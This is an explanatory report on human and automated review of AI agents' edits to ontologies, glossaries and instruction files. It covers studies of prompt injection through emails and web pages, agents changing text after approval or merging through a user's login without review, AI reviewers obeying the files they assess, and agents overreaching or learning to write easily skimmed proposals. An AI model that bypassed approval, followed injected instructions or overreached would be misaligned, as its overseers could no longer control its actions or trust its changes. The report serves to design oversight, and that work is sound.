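The editor settles the meaning before the agent touches the ontology, so the agent has a well-defined task. The curator can then concentrate on whether the edit matches the ticket and how it affects other terms. The editor's approval comes too early to catch those effects, but without it the agent would sometimes waste work on terms that don't belong in the ontology.

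Smaller edits can take a shorter route. A contributor can write a command in the ticket, for example to rename a numbered entry to "brush cell of tracheobronchial tree", and software makes exactly that edit and opens a pull request. The ticket already contains the exact wording, so an editor can judge it there.

The workflow Tan and colleagues described had several machine checks. Quality-control software catches common technical faults, and the reasoner flags claims that conflict with the recorded facts about species. The readable list of a change's consequences appears only when someone enters a command in the pull request. Another check compares the ontology with related ones, but it runs once a day and may find a conflict only after the merge.

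None of these checks can establish whether a definition agrees with the papers it cites. The project has built a tool, CLARA, to check this. It splits a definition into single assertions, retrieves the references and checks whether they support or contradict each assertion. In a pilot on 689 assertions, its precision and recall were both above 0.9. If those figures refer to finding unsupported assertions, fewer than one in ten of its warnings were false, and it missed fewer than one in ten real problems. CLARA is not yet in routine use, but the team plans to run it on every proposed edit to flag errors before an editor reads it. Until then, people have to check the references themselves.

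The project has merged pull requests from GitHub Copilot, which shows that a team can work this way. The merges don't show how many pull requests the curators refused or how many rounds of correction each one took, so they aren't evidence of whether two human steps work better than one.

### How much work reaches the reviewer

Checks that run before a person looks can cut the amount of review considerably. As an invented example, suppose agents produce 200 drafts a day and each takes 5 minutes to review. Reviewing them all takes 1,000 minutes, more than two people can do in an eight-hour day. If the checks reject 120 drafts first, the remaining 80 take 400 minutes, which one person can manage.

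The saving may well be smaller than 600 minutes, because the drafts that fail a machine check are often those that a person could reject quickly. If the 120 failing drafts would have taken 2 minutes each and the other 80 take 9.5 minutes each, the total without checks is still 1,000 minutes, but the checks save only 240. Agents may also correct rejected drafts and send them back. If 60 return in a form that passes, the reviewer has 140 drafts to read, which takes 700 minutes at 5 minutes each.

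Checks can reject good proposals too. If 12 of the 120 rejected drafts were good, the glossary loses 12 improvements a day, and the reviewer doesn't find out. Reading all the rejected drafts would take 600 minutes at the original rate and cancel the time saved. Reading 12 of them at random takes an hour and should find about one good draft a day, which is enough to show within a week or two that a check is too strict.

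The loss can be worse than it looks from the number, because a check tends to reject the same kind of proposal every time. Suppose the company rejects any new label if more than three-quarters of its tickets would also carry an existing label. "Blocked", the safer alternative to redefining "urgent", would have covered 150 tickets in March, but 120 of them (80%) were already "urgent", so the check rejects it. Redefining "urgent" adds no label, so that proposal passes, and the reviewer sees only the riskier option.

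A check can also pass a suspicious draft to the reviewer with a warning, as the Cell Ontology's team plans to do with CLARA. This takes more of the reviewer's time but avoids discarding good proposals. Outright rejection is better suited to faults that a program can confirm, such as a reference to an entry that doesn't exist.

### Comments, votes and optional approval

MatSci-YAMZ, the materials science platform that Greenberg and colleagues built, involves people before and after the AI drafts a definition, but its procedure doesn't require a named person to accept one. A participant enters a term with a definition and an example. A language model, Gemma3, then drafts its own definition, and the participants comment on it. They can also vote definitions up or down.

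In one exchange, a participant entered "dielectric" with the example "Glass is a dielectric material". The model defined it as a material that reduces the strength of the electric field between two conductors. The participant called this a good lay definition but wanted more detail. The model's second version explained how the material stores energy, but used polystyrene foam in packaging as its new example. The participant objected that packaging has little to do with electrical design. In the Cell Ontology, a curator would have to settle this objection before the definition entered the main copy.

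The small trial, which ran from late July to mid-September 2025, did not measure the quality of its 19 definitions, so it can't show whether the comments improved them or whether an approval gate would have improved them more.

LessWrong, a discussion site, tried a different arrangement in 2024. According to *JargonBot Beta Test*, a language model picked out terms that a post's readers might not know and drafted explanations of them. Readers saw an explanation by default only if the post's author had approved it, but they could choose to see the unapproved ones, with a warning that these were "AI slop" that the author might not endorse. The developers offered this choice because they worried that authors would approve too few terms.

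At first the tool ran automatically whenever an established author saved a draft. The developers soon switched this off because some people use drafts for private writing that they wouldn't want sent to an outside AI model. The post does not record what happened to the tool afterwards or how many explanations authors approved.

Optional approval was reasonable there, since an explanation helps one reader with one post, and nothing goes wrong if two readers see different versions. Optional approval would defeat the purpose of a shared glossary, because if the triage agent used unapproved definitions and the paging agent used only approved ones, they would give "urgent" different meanings.

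### Ontologies that people write and models repair

Some designs remove the need to approve each change. People may write the whole vocabulary in advance, or software may revise it before agents start work and then freeze it.

In *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026), a human expert writes the ontology and refines it when the system shows gaps. A language model derives the agents' roles and the rules that the system must never break from this ontology. The agents can only propose actions, and a central program blocks any that would break a rule. For example, if two agents share a $100,000 budget and want to spend $45,000 and $60,000, the program allows only one to proceed.

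Sterling proves that if the system starts in a permitted state, agents cannot move it into a forbidden one, even when they make mistakes or follow an attacker's instructions. The paper provides working code for two domains, the billing of drug tests and the disclosure of security flaws. But the program will also enforce a badly specified rule, so the proofs depend on the expert having written the right rules. They don't show that people write better ontologies than models do. As evidence for that, Sterling cites studies in which models did worse than people, but acknowledges one in which models could do better than novice engineers.

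*SecureGARD* (Xiong, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lets agents read the shared rules during operation but not change them. The rules state what an action requires, such as verifying a recipient's address before sending a file. Between periods of use, a language model proposes new rules from records of training tasks. Software accepts a proposal only if several independent tasks support it, the ontology stays logically consistent, certain protected conclusions still follow, and nothing conflicts with a separate set of tasks. The paper describes no human approval step.

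The experiments tested whether agents would obey malicious instructions hidden in material such as emails and web pages. No attack succeeded on three benchmarks with two models. On one of the benchmarks, Xiong and colleagues also compared the ontology before and after the software accepted 24 new rules. The share of successful attacks fell from 4.3% to zero, and success on ordinary tasks fell from 36.5% to 34.8%. This is good evidence that automatic checks can accept useful security rules, but it doesn't show whether a person would have refused or improved some of them. Reading all 24 at 5 minutes each would take two hours, so a company could add human approval before the freeze with little extra work.

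*Toward Effective and Reliable LLM Agents via Dynamic Ontology* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model as a judge. One model drafts a set of entity types and relations, and agents use them on training tasks. The judge reviews the agents' steps and their scores and suggests repairs for up to five rounds, and then the software freezes the result. In a travel-planning task, the judge identified that the entry for hotels lacked a minimum stay and a maximum number of guests, so agents could book rooms that didn't suit the party. It added both fields and later had the search function use them.

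Zhang and colleagues tested the system on travel planning, customer-relations work and questions over several data sources. On average, it performed better than the other agent designs they tried. With the stronger of two models, 55.9% of its travel plans met every requirement, compared with 51.5% for the next-best design. A version with only one round of repair did substantially worse, which suggests that the judge's repairs helped. They did not compare the judge with a human reviewer. They note that the method depends on the quality of the judge and on a reliable way to score tasks, and they suggest human feedback for open-ended tasks.

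A support glossary has no such score. The company could choose one, such as the number of missed four-hour deadlines, but a judge model might narrow "urgent" to fewer tickets, which would improve the score without helping any customer. Automated repair is more promising where a program can tell whether a task succeeded, as it can with a travel plan. Freezing the vocabulary during use is worthwhile even with human approval, because it prevents an agent that reads a malicious email from rewriting the rules for all the others.

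### Tying approval to the exact change

Approval has to apply to the last version of the text, because an agent may edit it after a person approves it. Suppose a person approves "reply within four hours" on Monday, and on Tuesday an agent tidies the pull request and changes the text to "reply within four working hours". If the system records only that the request has approval, the new wording takes effect without anyone having accepted it. The same can happen in the Cell Ontology's workflow, where the text changes with each round between curator and agent.

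*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) explains why agents make this problem worse. The person who approved a change used to make it under their own login, but now an agent may hold the login while a person approves the change in another window. A log entry recording the approval doesn't establish which version the person read or what evidence they had, and it doesn't stop the agent from merging something else.

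In their design, approval creates a permanent record that contains:

- a fingerprint of the text, computed so that any alteration produces a different one;
- the evidence that the reviewer saw;
- the version of the approval rules in force.

Only one small program has the login needed for the final action. Before acting, it compares the approval record with the pending change and confirms that the workflow included the required approval. If the reviewer edits the text while approving it, the record includes the original, the edit and the result.

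Any change to the text after approval invalidates the record, and the change may have to go back to a person. The system can show that person what has changed since the approved version, so they needn't start again. Sending back every small change would still be tedious. Bindschaedler and colleagues let software ignore differences in line endings, and differences in spacing only where the approval rules declare them irrelevant.

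New evidence should also reopen the decision. Suppose a person approves a new definition of "urgent" after seeing that a paging rule and a monthly report depend on the term. Before the merge, the finance team starts using "urgent" to calculate refunds. The reviewer might now refuse the change, even though its text is the same. In Guarded Commits, the system may reuse an earlier decision only if the current evidence matches the earlier evidence, which for code includes the test results. But within a single approval, the final check relies on evidence collected earlier, so it might not detect the finance team's new use. The company should list the dependants again just before the merge and return the change to the reviewer if the list has grown.

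Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design on 271,035 public records of code reviews, translations and writing suggestions, but not in a working company. They measured how often an earlier decision on a matching case could replace a new review. For code, where the match had to be very close, this would have avoided 0.9% of reviews, and the reused decision differed from the recorded human one in 0.04% of all cases. For translations, it would have avoided 16.8% of reviews, with disagreement in 5.3% of all cases, or about a third of the reviews avoided. A disagreement isn't necessarily an error, and some may have arisen because translation cases counted as matching if they had the same source text and languages, even if the draft translations differed. A stored approval can safely replace a new one only if the comparison between cases includes everything the reviewer would have considered.

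The design also fails if an agent can edit the file without going through the approval program, which many coding agents could do because they run with access to their user's login. At the support company, agents should be able to read the glossary and propose edits, but only the approval program should have permission to merge them.

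## What reviewers catch and miss

An approval record can show which text a person accepted, but not how carefully they read it. Most of the direct evidence about how carefully people read comes from software projects. Yang and colleagues examined the reviews of 2,870 pull requests that changed instruction files. In 2,078 of those pull requests, no reviewer, human or automatic, made an evaluative point about the instructions.

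### How reviewers handle instruction files

Yang and colleagues searched an April 2026 snapshot of public code for commits that touched instruction files and traced these to pull requests on GitHub. They kept pull requests that had a comment from someone other than the author and came from projects with more than 100 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or follow. Two researchers read the comments without knowing who wrote them. They called a comment substantive if it raised a concern about the change's content, placement, naming or governance, so "looks good to me" didn't count. They agreed closely on which comments were substantive (a kappa of 0.92, where 1 means perfect agreement) and less closely on the kind of concern (0.72).

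| What reviewers did | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Left no comment, apart from automatic notices of a skipped or failed review | 721 | 25.1% |
| Commented, but not on the instruction file | 949 | 33.1% |
| Commented on the instruction file without a substantive point | 408 | 14.2% |
| Made at least one substantive point about the instruction file | 792 | 27.6% |

The paper gives 71.9% as the share of pull requests without substantive review, but its counts come to 72.4%. The other 27.6% is 792 pull requests. In 197 of those, only AI reviewers or other tools took part, so people substantively reviewed at most 595, about a fifth of the total. The list of human concerns that the researchers later confirmed covers 468 pull requests, or about one in six.

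Of the pull requests, 1,979 (69%) included other files besides the instruction file, typically four and most often code. This probably explains many of the 949 cases where reviewers commented only on something else. Comparing them with pull requests that changed only instructions would give better evidence.

The figures may understate the problem in public projects, since the sample leaves out small projects and every pull request that nobody commented on. But they may also make reviewers look more careless than they are, because someone who reads a new rule closely, finds nothing wrong and writes "looks good to me" is counted with someone who never opened the file. Reviewers whom a company pays to approve changes could also do better than volunteers.

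People's later edits to agents' text are also hard to interpret. In *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?*, Yamasaki, Joshua and colleagues (2026) found 119 files in documentation-related pull requests that a person edited after an agent had. In 41 of them, the person deleted no lines. That could mean that nobody checked the agent's work or that it was good, and the researchers didn't look at review comments or at what people added.

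### What people and AI reviewers comment on

Yang and colleagues sorted the substantive comments into 16 kinds of concern. Nine of them best show the contrast between human and AI reviewers. The percentages are shares of each group's comments on instruction files (2,687 by people and 2,042 by AI reviewers).

| Concern | Example | People | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something is missing | The file should list what a test requires | 24.6% | 5.4% |
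| A stated fact is wrong | A command does more than the file claims | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| The content has no value | A section only lists the project's dependencies | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| The rule may not be warranted | Should agents use this feature at all? | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| The content is out of date | A problem no longer occurs since the project changed tools | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| The content is invented | The file mentions a folder that the project never had | 1.5% | 0.3% |
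| A command or link doesn't work | A link has the wrong capital letters | 5.1% | 8.2% |
| The file contradicts another source | It names a different software version from the project's settings | 4.5% | 11.6% |
| Spelling, layout or formatting | "Multpile" for "multiple" | 2.8% | 19.0% |

The two groups hardly differed on security (1.6% and 1.8%). People were far more likely than AI reviewers to ask whether a rule was complete, true or needed. At the support company, an AI reviewer might notice that a glossary entry refers to a label that doesn't exist, while a person would be more likely to ask why customers with a two-day contract should count as "urgent".

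AI reviewers also produced more comments without any judgement. About 40% of their comments were file-by-file summaries of the change, while 19% of people's comments were bare approvals. A summary can mislead a busy approver more than a bare approval can, because it looks like the result of a close reading.

People and AI reviewers both commented on 139 pull requests that contained an AI-written instruction file. In 109 of these (78%), a person raised at least one concern that the AI had missed. The comparison doesn't show how often the AI found something that people had missed. People may have left spelling mistakes alone because an AI reviewer had already pointed them out, so part of the contrast may come from a sensible division of labour.

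### Are AI reviewers "structurally blind"?

Yang and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers are "structurally blind" to concerns that need human judgement. To test what the tools could do when asked for a review, they restored 446 of the pull requests to their state at the time of the original review and ran three products' own review functions on them. The tools had access to the whole repository but not to the web. Two human judges compared the results with 1,912 concerns that people had raised and the researchers had checked. An AI review matched a concern if it contained a passage raising the same concern in the same direction, even if the wording or suggested fix differed.

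Codex, running GPT-5.5, recovered 25 of the concerns (1.3%). Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, recovered 62 (3.2%), and OpenCode, running DeepSeek V4 Pro, recovered 75 (3.9%). Together they recovered 132 (6.9%). Authors acted on 71% of the concerns that all three tools missed and that had a recorded outcome, so the missed concerns weren't trivial. This is strong evidence that these tools, used in this way, can't replace the people who reviewed the files.

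The result is weaker evidence that the tools struggle with judgement in particular, because they also did badly on concerns that need little judgement. OpenCode recovered 2 of 76 concerns about formatting and 5 of 98 about unwarranted rules, and the other two tools recovered none of the formatting concerns. If judgement were the main obstacle, the tools should have found most of the formatting mistakes. The claim fits better for worthless content, where one tool recovered 1 of 146 concerns and the others recovered none, and for invented content, where no tool recovered any of the 38 concerns.

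The benchmark also lacks a human comparison. Each pull request averaged about four confirmed concerns, and a second person reviewing the same file might well have raised different ones. A score of 3.9% is very poor if two people typically share a third of their concerns, but less so if they share a tenth. The tools got no credit for valid points that the original reviewers hadn't made, and nobody measured how many of their other comments were right.

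Low effort may also explain the scores. Almost a third of Codex's reviews (141 of 446) were shorter than 600 characters, and Yang and colleagues attribute the ranking of the tools to how far each engaged with the instructions. Better directions might therefore raise the scores. Newer models might too, since none of the three is its maker's strongest today, so it is too early to call 6.9% a limit of the task. However, the researchers also cite a code-review benchmark in which single tools recovered between 20% and 32% of the concerns. The scoring rules differ, but the size of the gap suggests that instruction files are harder for these tools to review than code.

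One of the paper's explanations is structural. The AI reviewers loaded the file under review as their own instructions, and in several cases obeyed the rules they were supposed to assess. A team could prevent this by loading the last approved version as the reviewer's instructions and supplying the proposed version as ordinary text. It is unclear whether this would help the tools find more problems.

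The tools also sometimes made confident mistakes. A file for one Microsoft project mentioned a folder that didn't exist, and OpenCode praised the file for its correct folder structure. Codex and Claude Code both recommended that a file name Java 25 as the latest long-term-support version, although a human reviewer had confirmed that Java 21 was correct. The paper describes this as an invention. But Java 25 became a long-term-support release in September 2025, so the tools may have checked an old file against later facts.

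AI review of a shared convention is most useful as an additional check on spelling, references and contradictions. An AI reviewer's approval shouldn't count as human approval. It may be better to show the human reviewer the AI's comments only after they have formed their own view, so that mistaken praise doesn't influence them.

### Knowledge of the subject

People differ in how well they judge AI-written definitions. *Dynamic Retrieval Augmented Generation of Ontologies using Artificial Intelligence (DRAGON-AI)* (Toro and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of a tool that uses a language model to write parts of an ontology. Twenty-four ontology editors and curators assessed its work, at least two per ontology. They judged its proposed relationships to be generally correct but incomplete, and its definitions to be decent but worse than those written by people. More experienced evaluators tended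 to see a larger difference in quality between human and AI definitions.

Less experienced evaluators therefore tended to rate the AI's definitions closer to the human ones, which suggests that they would approve more faulty ones. But the evaluators rated quality and didn't decide whether a definition should enter an ontology, so we can't infer from the result how many wrong definitions either group would have approved. Experienced editors may also have marked the AI down for harmless departures from their usual style. Models have improved a great deal since 2023. If they now make fewer obvious mistakes, the remaining ones may take more knowledge to spot, as when the materials scientist questioned whether melting is always due to heat.

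Some projects want contributors to have this knowledge before the review starts. *LLVM AI tool policy*, a proposal for the open-source compiler project LLVM, originally focused on the size of AI-assisted contributions. After feedback, its emphasis changed to having a human in the loop who understands the work well enough to answer questions about it. The requirement applies to the contributor, but it also helps the reviewer, who can ask a question and see whether the answer makes sense.

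When an agent proposes a glossary change on its own, there may be no such contributor. The support company could name someone on the support team to answer for each proposal. A useful question about the redefinition of "urgent" would be which customers will lose the label. Anyone who knows the contracts would think of the invoices due the same day, but someone who only agrees that the new sentence is clearer probably wouldn't.

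### How often people approve what agents ask

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Approval fatigue develops over time, as people who face repeated requests stop paying attention to them. Either can make approval a formality, but the remedies differ. Rest and fewer requests should reduce fatigue, but may do little for a reviewer who trusts the machine too much from the start.

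Most of the recent evidence concerns permission prompts, in which a coding agent asks to run a command or change a file. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered questions about these prompts. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and more than three-quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain wider privileges. These are self-reports, and actual behaviour may be less careful.

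Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93%. Neither figure proves that users are careless, because if one request in a hundred is harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99% of them.

A better test includes requests that a reviewer should refuse. Anthropic ran such a test with dangerous commands, and the developer site Hyrax reports the results. Testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not decline.

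The fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% is consistent with fatigue. But the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even at the beginning of a session, so breaks and shorter sessions would solve only part of the problem. With the invented figures used earlier for the redefinition of "urgent", a review is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches more than 10% of defects, so a 17% catch rate would be enough but 5% would not.

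Anthropic used these results to justify making automatic approval the default in a product it sells, so an independent replication would be valuable. The classifier's success also doesn't extend to shared conventions. A program can learn to recognize dangerous commands, but the AI reviewers in the study of instruction files did very badly at judging whether a rule was true or needed.

One reason reviewers make poor decisions is that the prompt doesn't show what will happen if they approve. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in working products are a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 cases, the user let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't make the command's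 effects clear. A changed line in a glossary also doesn't show reviewers what the change will affect.

But clearer prompts may not be enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the day's goals, such as reading bank records to help with a travel budget. Each action came with a plain-language description that included the data, recipient or amount involved. Yet Salerno and colleagues report that, across 113 participants, a person explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions. These actions could look useful, so a reviewer had to ask whether anyone wanted them. People reviewing a new rule in an instruction file face the same difficulty, because a rule may sound helpful even if nobody needs it.

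People should find it easier to review a proposed convention carefully than a permission prompt, because a prompt interrupts a task they want the agent to finish, whereas a proposed definition can wait until they have time. According to Hyrax, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% isn't a rate of errors found. But the difference suggests that people engage more with a longer proposal they see once than with a stream of small requests.

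### The dispute over repeated approval

In June 2026, The Register published an interview with Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, who thinks people overrate their own reliability (Lyons 2026, *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*). The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports that he compares approvers to hospital nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but become less disciplined after weeks of false ones. He says people who repeatedly approve agents' actions also start well, then do an acceptable job, and soon a poor one.

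Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity, and the logs record on whose behalf it acted. If an agent causes an outage, the person who deployed it is responsible, even if nobody approved the particular step. Fixed rules also prohibit destructive actions, and each agent has limited privileges.

He argues from experience and analogy, but the falling detection rate in Anthropic's test is consistent with his view. He is criticizing routine approval of many actions, though, and Amazon hasn't given up approval altogether. Its cloud business, AWS, documents a way to pause an automated workflow until a reviewer has decided. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a column in The Straits Times, mentions reports that Amazon requires senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

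The number of decisions per person therefore matters a great deal. A reviewer who gets three glossary proposals a week is unlikely to become numb to them, but one who gets 80 a day may soon become numb, like Brandwine's nurses. His alternative is better suited to changes that are easy to correct afterwards, such as a new synonym, than to a redefinition of "urgent".

Defenders of approval often value it because it makes a named person accountable. This works only if that person had a real chance to find the mistake. The column in The Straits Times cites Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the human in an automated system takes the blame for its failure, as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash. If the approver of a new definition saw one changed line and had ten seconds to decide, disciplining them would leave the cause of the error in place. A fair record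 would include what the approver could see and how many other requests they had that day.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, share much of Brandwine's diagnosis but want to improve human oversight instead of relying on it less. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they most need to intervene. They think supervising AI agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires. They also warn of a feedback loop in which agents trained to win approval from tired reviewers may learn to write proposals that are easy to skim.

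Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions while a plan is under way. They accept that better explanations can help, but point out that explanations may be wrong and may increase misplaced trust. Their paper takes a position and reviews other research, but doesn't test whether its proposed remedies work together. The evidence for fatigue within a session is more direct than the evidence that glossary reviewers lose their skill over months. If their skill does fade, breaks won't restore it, and reviewers would need to write some definitions without an agent's draft.

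### Making the review more demanding

Several of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues list make the reviewer think before agreeing. In one, the reviewer records their own view before seeing the AI's recommendation. For a redefinition of "urgent", they could read the request, write down which tickets the word ought to cover and list the systems that use it, all before opening the agent's draft. A reviewer who had written "anything we must answer within four hours" would notice that the draft leaves out the 80 tickets with short deadlines.

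Another method is to have the reviewer answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" The answer might be that no customer contract uses the word "urgent", a claim someone can check. A box marked "reason for approval" is less useful, because people can fill it with "looks fine" or have an agent fill it for them. Both methods take time and users may dislike them, so they are best kept for redefinitions, mergers and other changes that could do serious damage.

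The study of instruction files also suggests putting convention changes in their own pull requests, so that reviewers would have only the convention to discuss. But a rule and the code it describes can stop matching if one is merged without the other. To avoid this, a team can open two linked requests and merge them together, or keep a single request but require a separate approval for the instruction file. The second approver should be someone who knows the convention's subject, who may not be the person best qualified to review the code.

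The reviewer also shouldn't gain from the approval. Mitchell and colleagues recommend separating the two roles and removing targets that reward volume. A manager whose monthly figures would improve if fewer tickets counted as "urgent" is a poor choice to approve a new definition of the term, however well they know the subject.

### Planted errors

None of these measures shows how many mistakes a reviewer misses, because a company can't count the ones nobody has found. A planted error is a known mistake that someone puts among the real proposals to see whether the reviewer catches it. Mitchell and colleagues call such items canaries and suggest that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, different duties or retraining.

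Suppose the support company plants one error each working day for four weeks, and the reviewer catches 12 of the 20. The estimated detection rate is 60%, but with so few errors the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. If the reviewer caught 60 of 100, the interval would run from about 50% to 70%. A small company can therefore learn fairly soon whether its reviewers catch almost nothing, but it needs much longer to tell a good reviewer from an average one.

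The result also depends on which errors the company plants. Planting misspelled labels would inflate the catch rate and show little about how well reviewers check definitions. Better examples would resemble mistakes that have caused trouble or nearly done so, such as changing "four hours" to "four working hours", merging two labels that a report counts separately, or adding a sensible-sounding rule that nobody needs. Someone who knows the subject has to write them and should check that each one is wrong. If every planted error is the same type, reviewers will learn to look for that type and may overlook others.

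Planting errors is a way of monitoring staff, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the results to judge performance. Reviewers who fear for their jobs may start rejecting good proposals. The company can reduce this risk by telling reviewers that it plants errors, showing them the ones they missed, and reporting results for the team instead of for each person. It should also count how many good proposals reviewers reject, since someone who rejects everything will catch every planted error.

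Planted errors must never reach the agents. The approval program can keep a private list of them and block them from being merged, even after a reviewer has accepted them. The company also has to keep them out of any branch or draft folder that an agent reads, because an agent may act on an unmerged false definition of "urgent".

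## How much evidence justifies less review

Suppose the support company has reviewed 300 synonyms proposed by its agent, found nothing wrong, and wants to stop reviewing synonyms. The decision should depend on how it chose those 300, how well its reviewers read them, and whether future synonyms will resemble them.

### A definition of maturity

Maturity here means that one model, working in one workflow, has a measured record of few defects in one class of changes. A proposal is defective if a reviewer should not accept it as written, even if the reviewer corrects and then approves it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* likewise ties a record to the model version, the prompts and the surrounding software, and keeps separate records for different kinds of action. It says that hundreds of clean service restarts do not show whether the same agent can safely replace login credentials.

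People can easily mistake an agent's length of service, number of changes or familiarity for maturity. An agent that has worked on the glossary for a year may have redefined only four entries. Another may have made 10,000 changes that nobody checked, so nobody knows its defect rate. Staff may feel comfortable with an agent only because they are used to it.

A high approval rate can be misleading evidence for reducing review. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that if a user always approves web searches, the system could start approving them automatically. This is reasonable for web searches, which rarely do harm. But for a glossary, the same rule would remove review soonest where reviewers were approving changes without reading them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the example of a reviewer who approves every database query, but only after correcting its time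 window or target. The approval rate is 100%, yet the agent would repeat those errors if it worked alone. The book also discusses a practitioner's proposal to widen an agent's authority once people approve about 95% of its proposals unchanged, and notes that no measurement supports that figure.

A useful record includes the decision on each proposal, any edits the reviewer made, and what happened afterwards. It must cover proposals that reviewers refused or never answered, since leaving these out makes the agent look better than it is. If approvals without edits become more common while people also reverse more changes later, the reviewers may have become less careful.

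### What a clean sample can rule out

Let *p* be the true defect rate in a class, and suppose the company picks *n* changes at random and its reviewers catch every defect. Each change is sound with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* are sound with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the defect rate at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

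Any higher rate would make a clean sample even less likely. For samples larger than about 30, the limit is close to 3/*n*, which doctors call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications.

| Clean reviews | 95% upper limit on the defect rate |
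|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 149 | 2% |
| 300 | 1% |

Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, use this formula to criticise the common rule that an agent may act alone after ten clean approvals. The problem is that ten clean trials can't rule out a failure rate of one in four. They warn that 26% is not the chance that the eleventh action will fail. That chance would be one in twelve, or about 8%, if every failure rate had seemed equally likely at the start. Their company, Pheo, makes a product that controls agents' actions, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on the product.

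The company should also fix the sample size in advance. If it restarts its count after every defect and stops reviewing after 59 clean changes in a row, an agent with a 5% defect rate will eventually reach that target, after 392 reviews on average by Taneja and Weber's formula. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a proof by Littlewood and Wright that counting the failure along with the earlier successes, and assuming that the repair changed nothing, is more conservative than starting again. For example, if the fifth change was defective and the next 59 were sound, the full record is one defect in 64, and the upper limit on the defect rate is about 7% instead of 5%.

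### Correcting for missed defects

Reviewers miss some defects, so a record with no reported defects may still include bad changes. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, says that when a study finds no side effects, readers should ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for them.

If reviewers catch a share *s* of defects, each review finds one with probability *p* × *s*. The formula then gives a limit on *p* × *s*, which we divide by *s* to get the limit on *p*. After 300 clean reviews, that limit is about 2% if reviewers catch half of all defects (1% ÷ 0.5) and 10% if they catch one in ten.

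The company's planted errors gave an estimate for *s* of 60%, with an interval from 36% to 81%. The limit after 300 clean reviews is 1.7% if *s* is 60%, and 2.8% if *s* is 36%, the cautious end of the interval.

Dividing by one average catch rate can still hide a kind of defect that reviewers never catch. If no reviewer has read the customer contracts, reviewers will miss every synonym that conflicts with a contract, however many synonyms they review, so finding no conflicts is not evidence that they are rare.

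### The ontology-link study

*Continuous Ontology Assurance through External Resources* (Lämmel, 2026) describes a project that reviewed some of a model's judgements and accepted others without checking them. The project maintains an ontology of software languages. Under its policy, each of 600 entries, such as languages and tools, should link to exactly one English Wikipedia article, unless the editors mark it as having no suitable article. Only 405 entries complied at first. A language model examined every entry and judged whether its links should stay.

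| The model's assessment | Entries | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| The existing link is right | 287 | None |
| The existing links need changing | 204 | All reviewed and confirmed |
| There is no link yet | 109 | First ten reviewed, then the whole package confirmed |

Software carried out 1,117 automatically written queries and updates in all, and every entry then complied.

Lämmel gives reasons for the different levels of review. The project assumed that people had added the existing links deliberately, and the model now supported them too. Nearly all the replacements either removed duplicate links or changed links to DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, to links to Wikipedia itself. The project left a closer check of the new links' relevance and suitability to another component, which the paper does not describe. Programs had also confirmed that the proposed articles existed and that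 the model had reported the existing links correctly.

The final score of 600 out of 600 measures only whether the links have the right form. Lämmel points out that a valid link may still be unsuitable. For example, a link from the entry for the programming language Ruby to the article on the gemstone would count as valid.

No one has reviewed the 287 links that the model supported, so the formula gives no limit on their error rate. Agreement between an editor and the model is some evidence that a link is correct, but both could choose the wrong article because it has the right name. Checking 59 of these links at random would take about an hour at one minute each, and finding no errors would put the limit at about 5%.

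A person reviewed all 204 replacements and found no errors. This suggests an error rate of at most 1.5% for future replacements, or 2.9% if the reviewer catches only half the errors. These estimates don't apply to the 109 new links, because finding the right article from scratch is harder than removing a duplicate.

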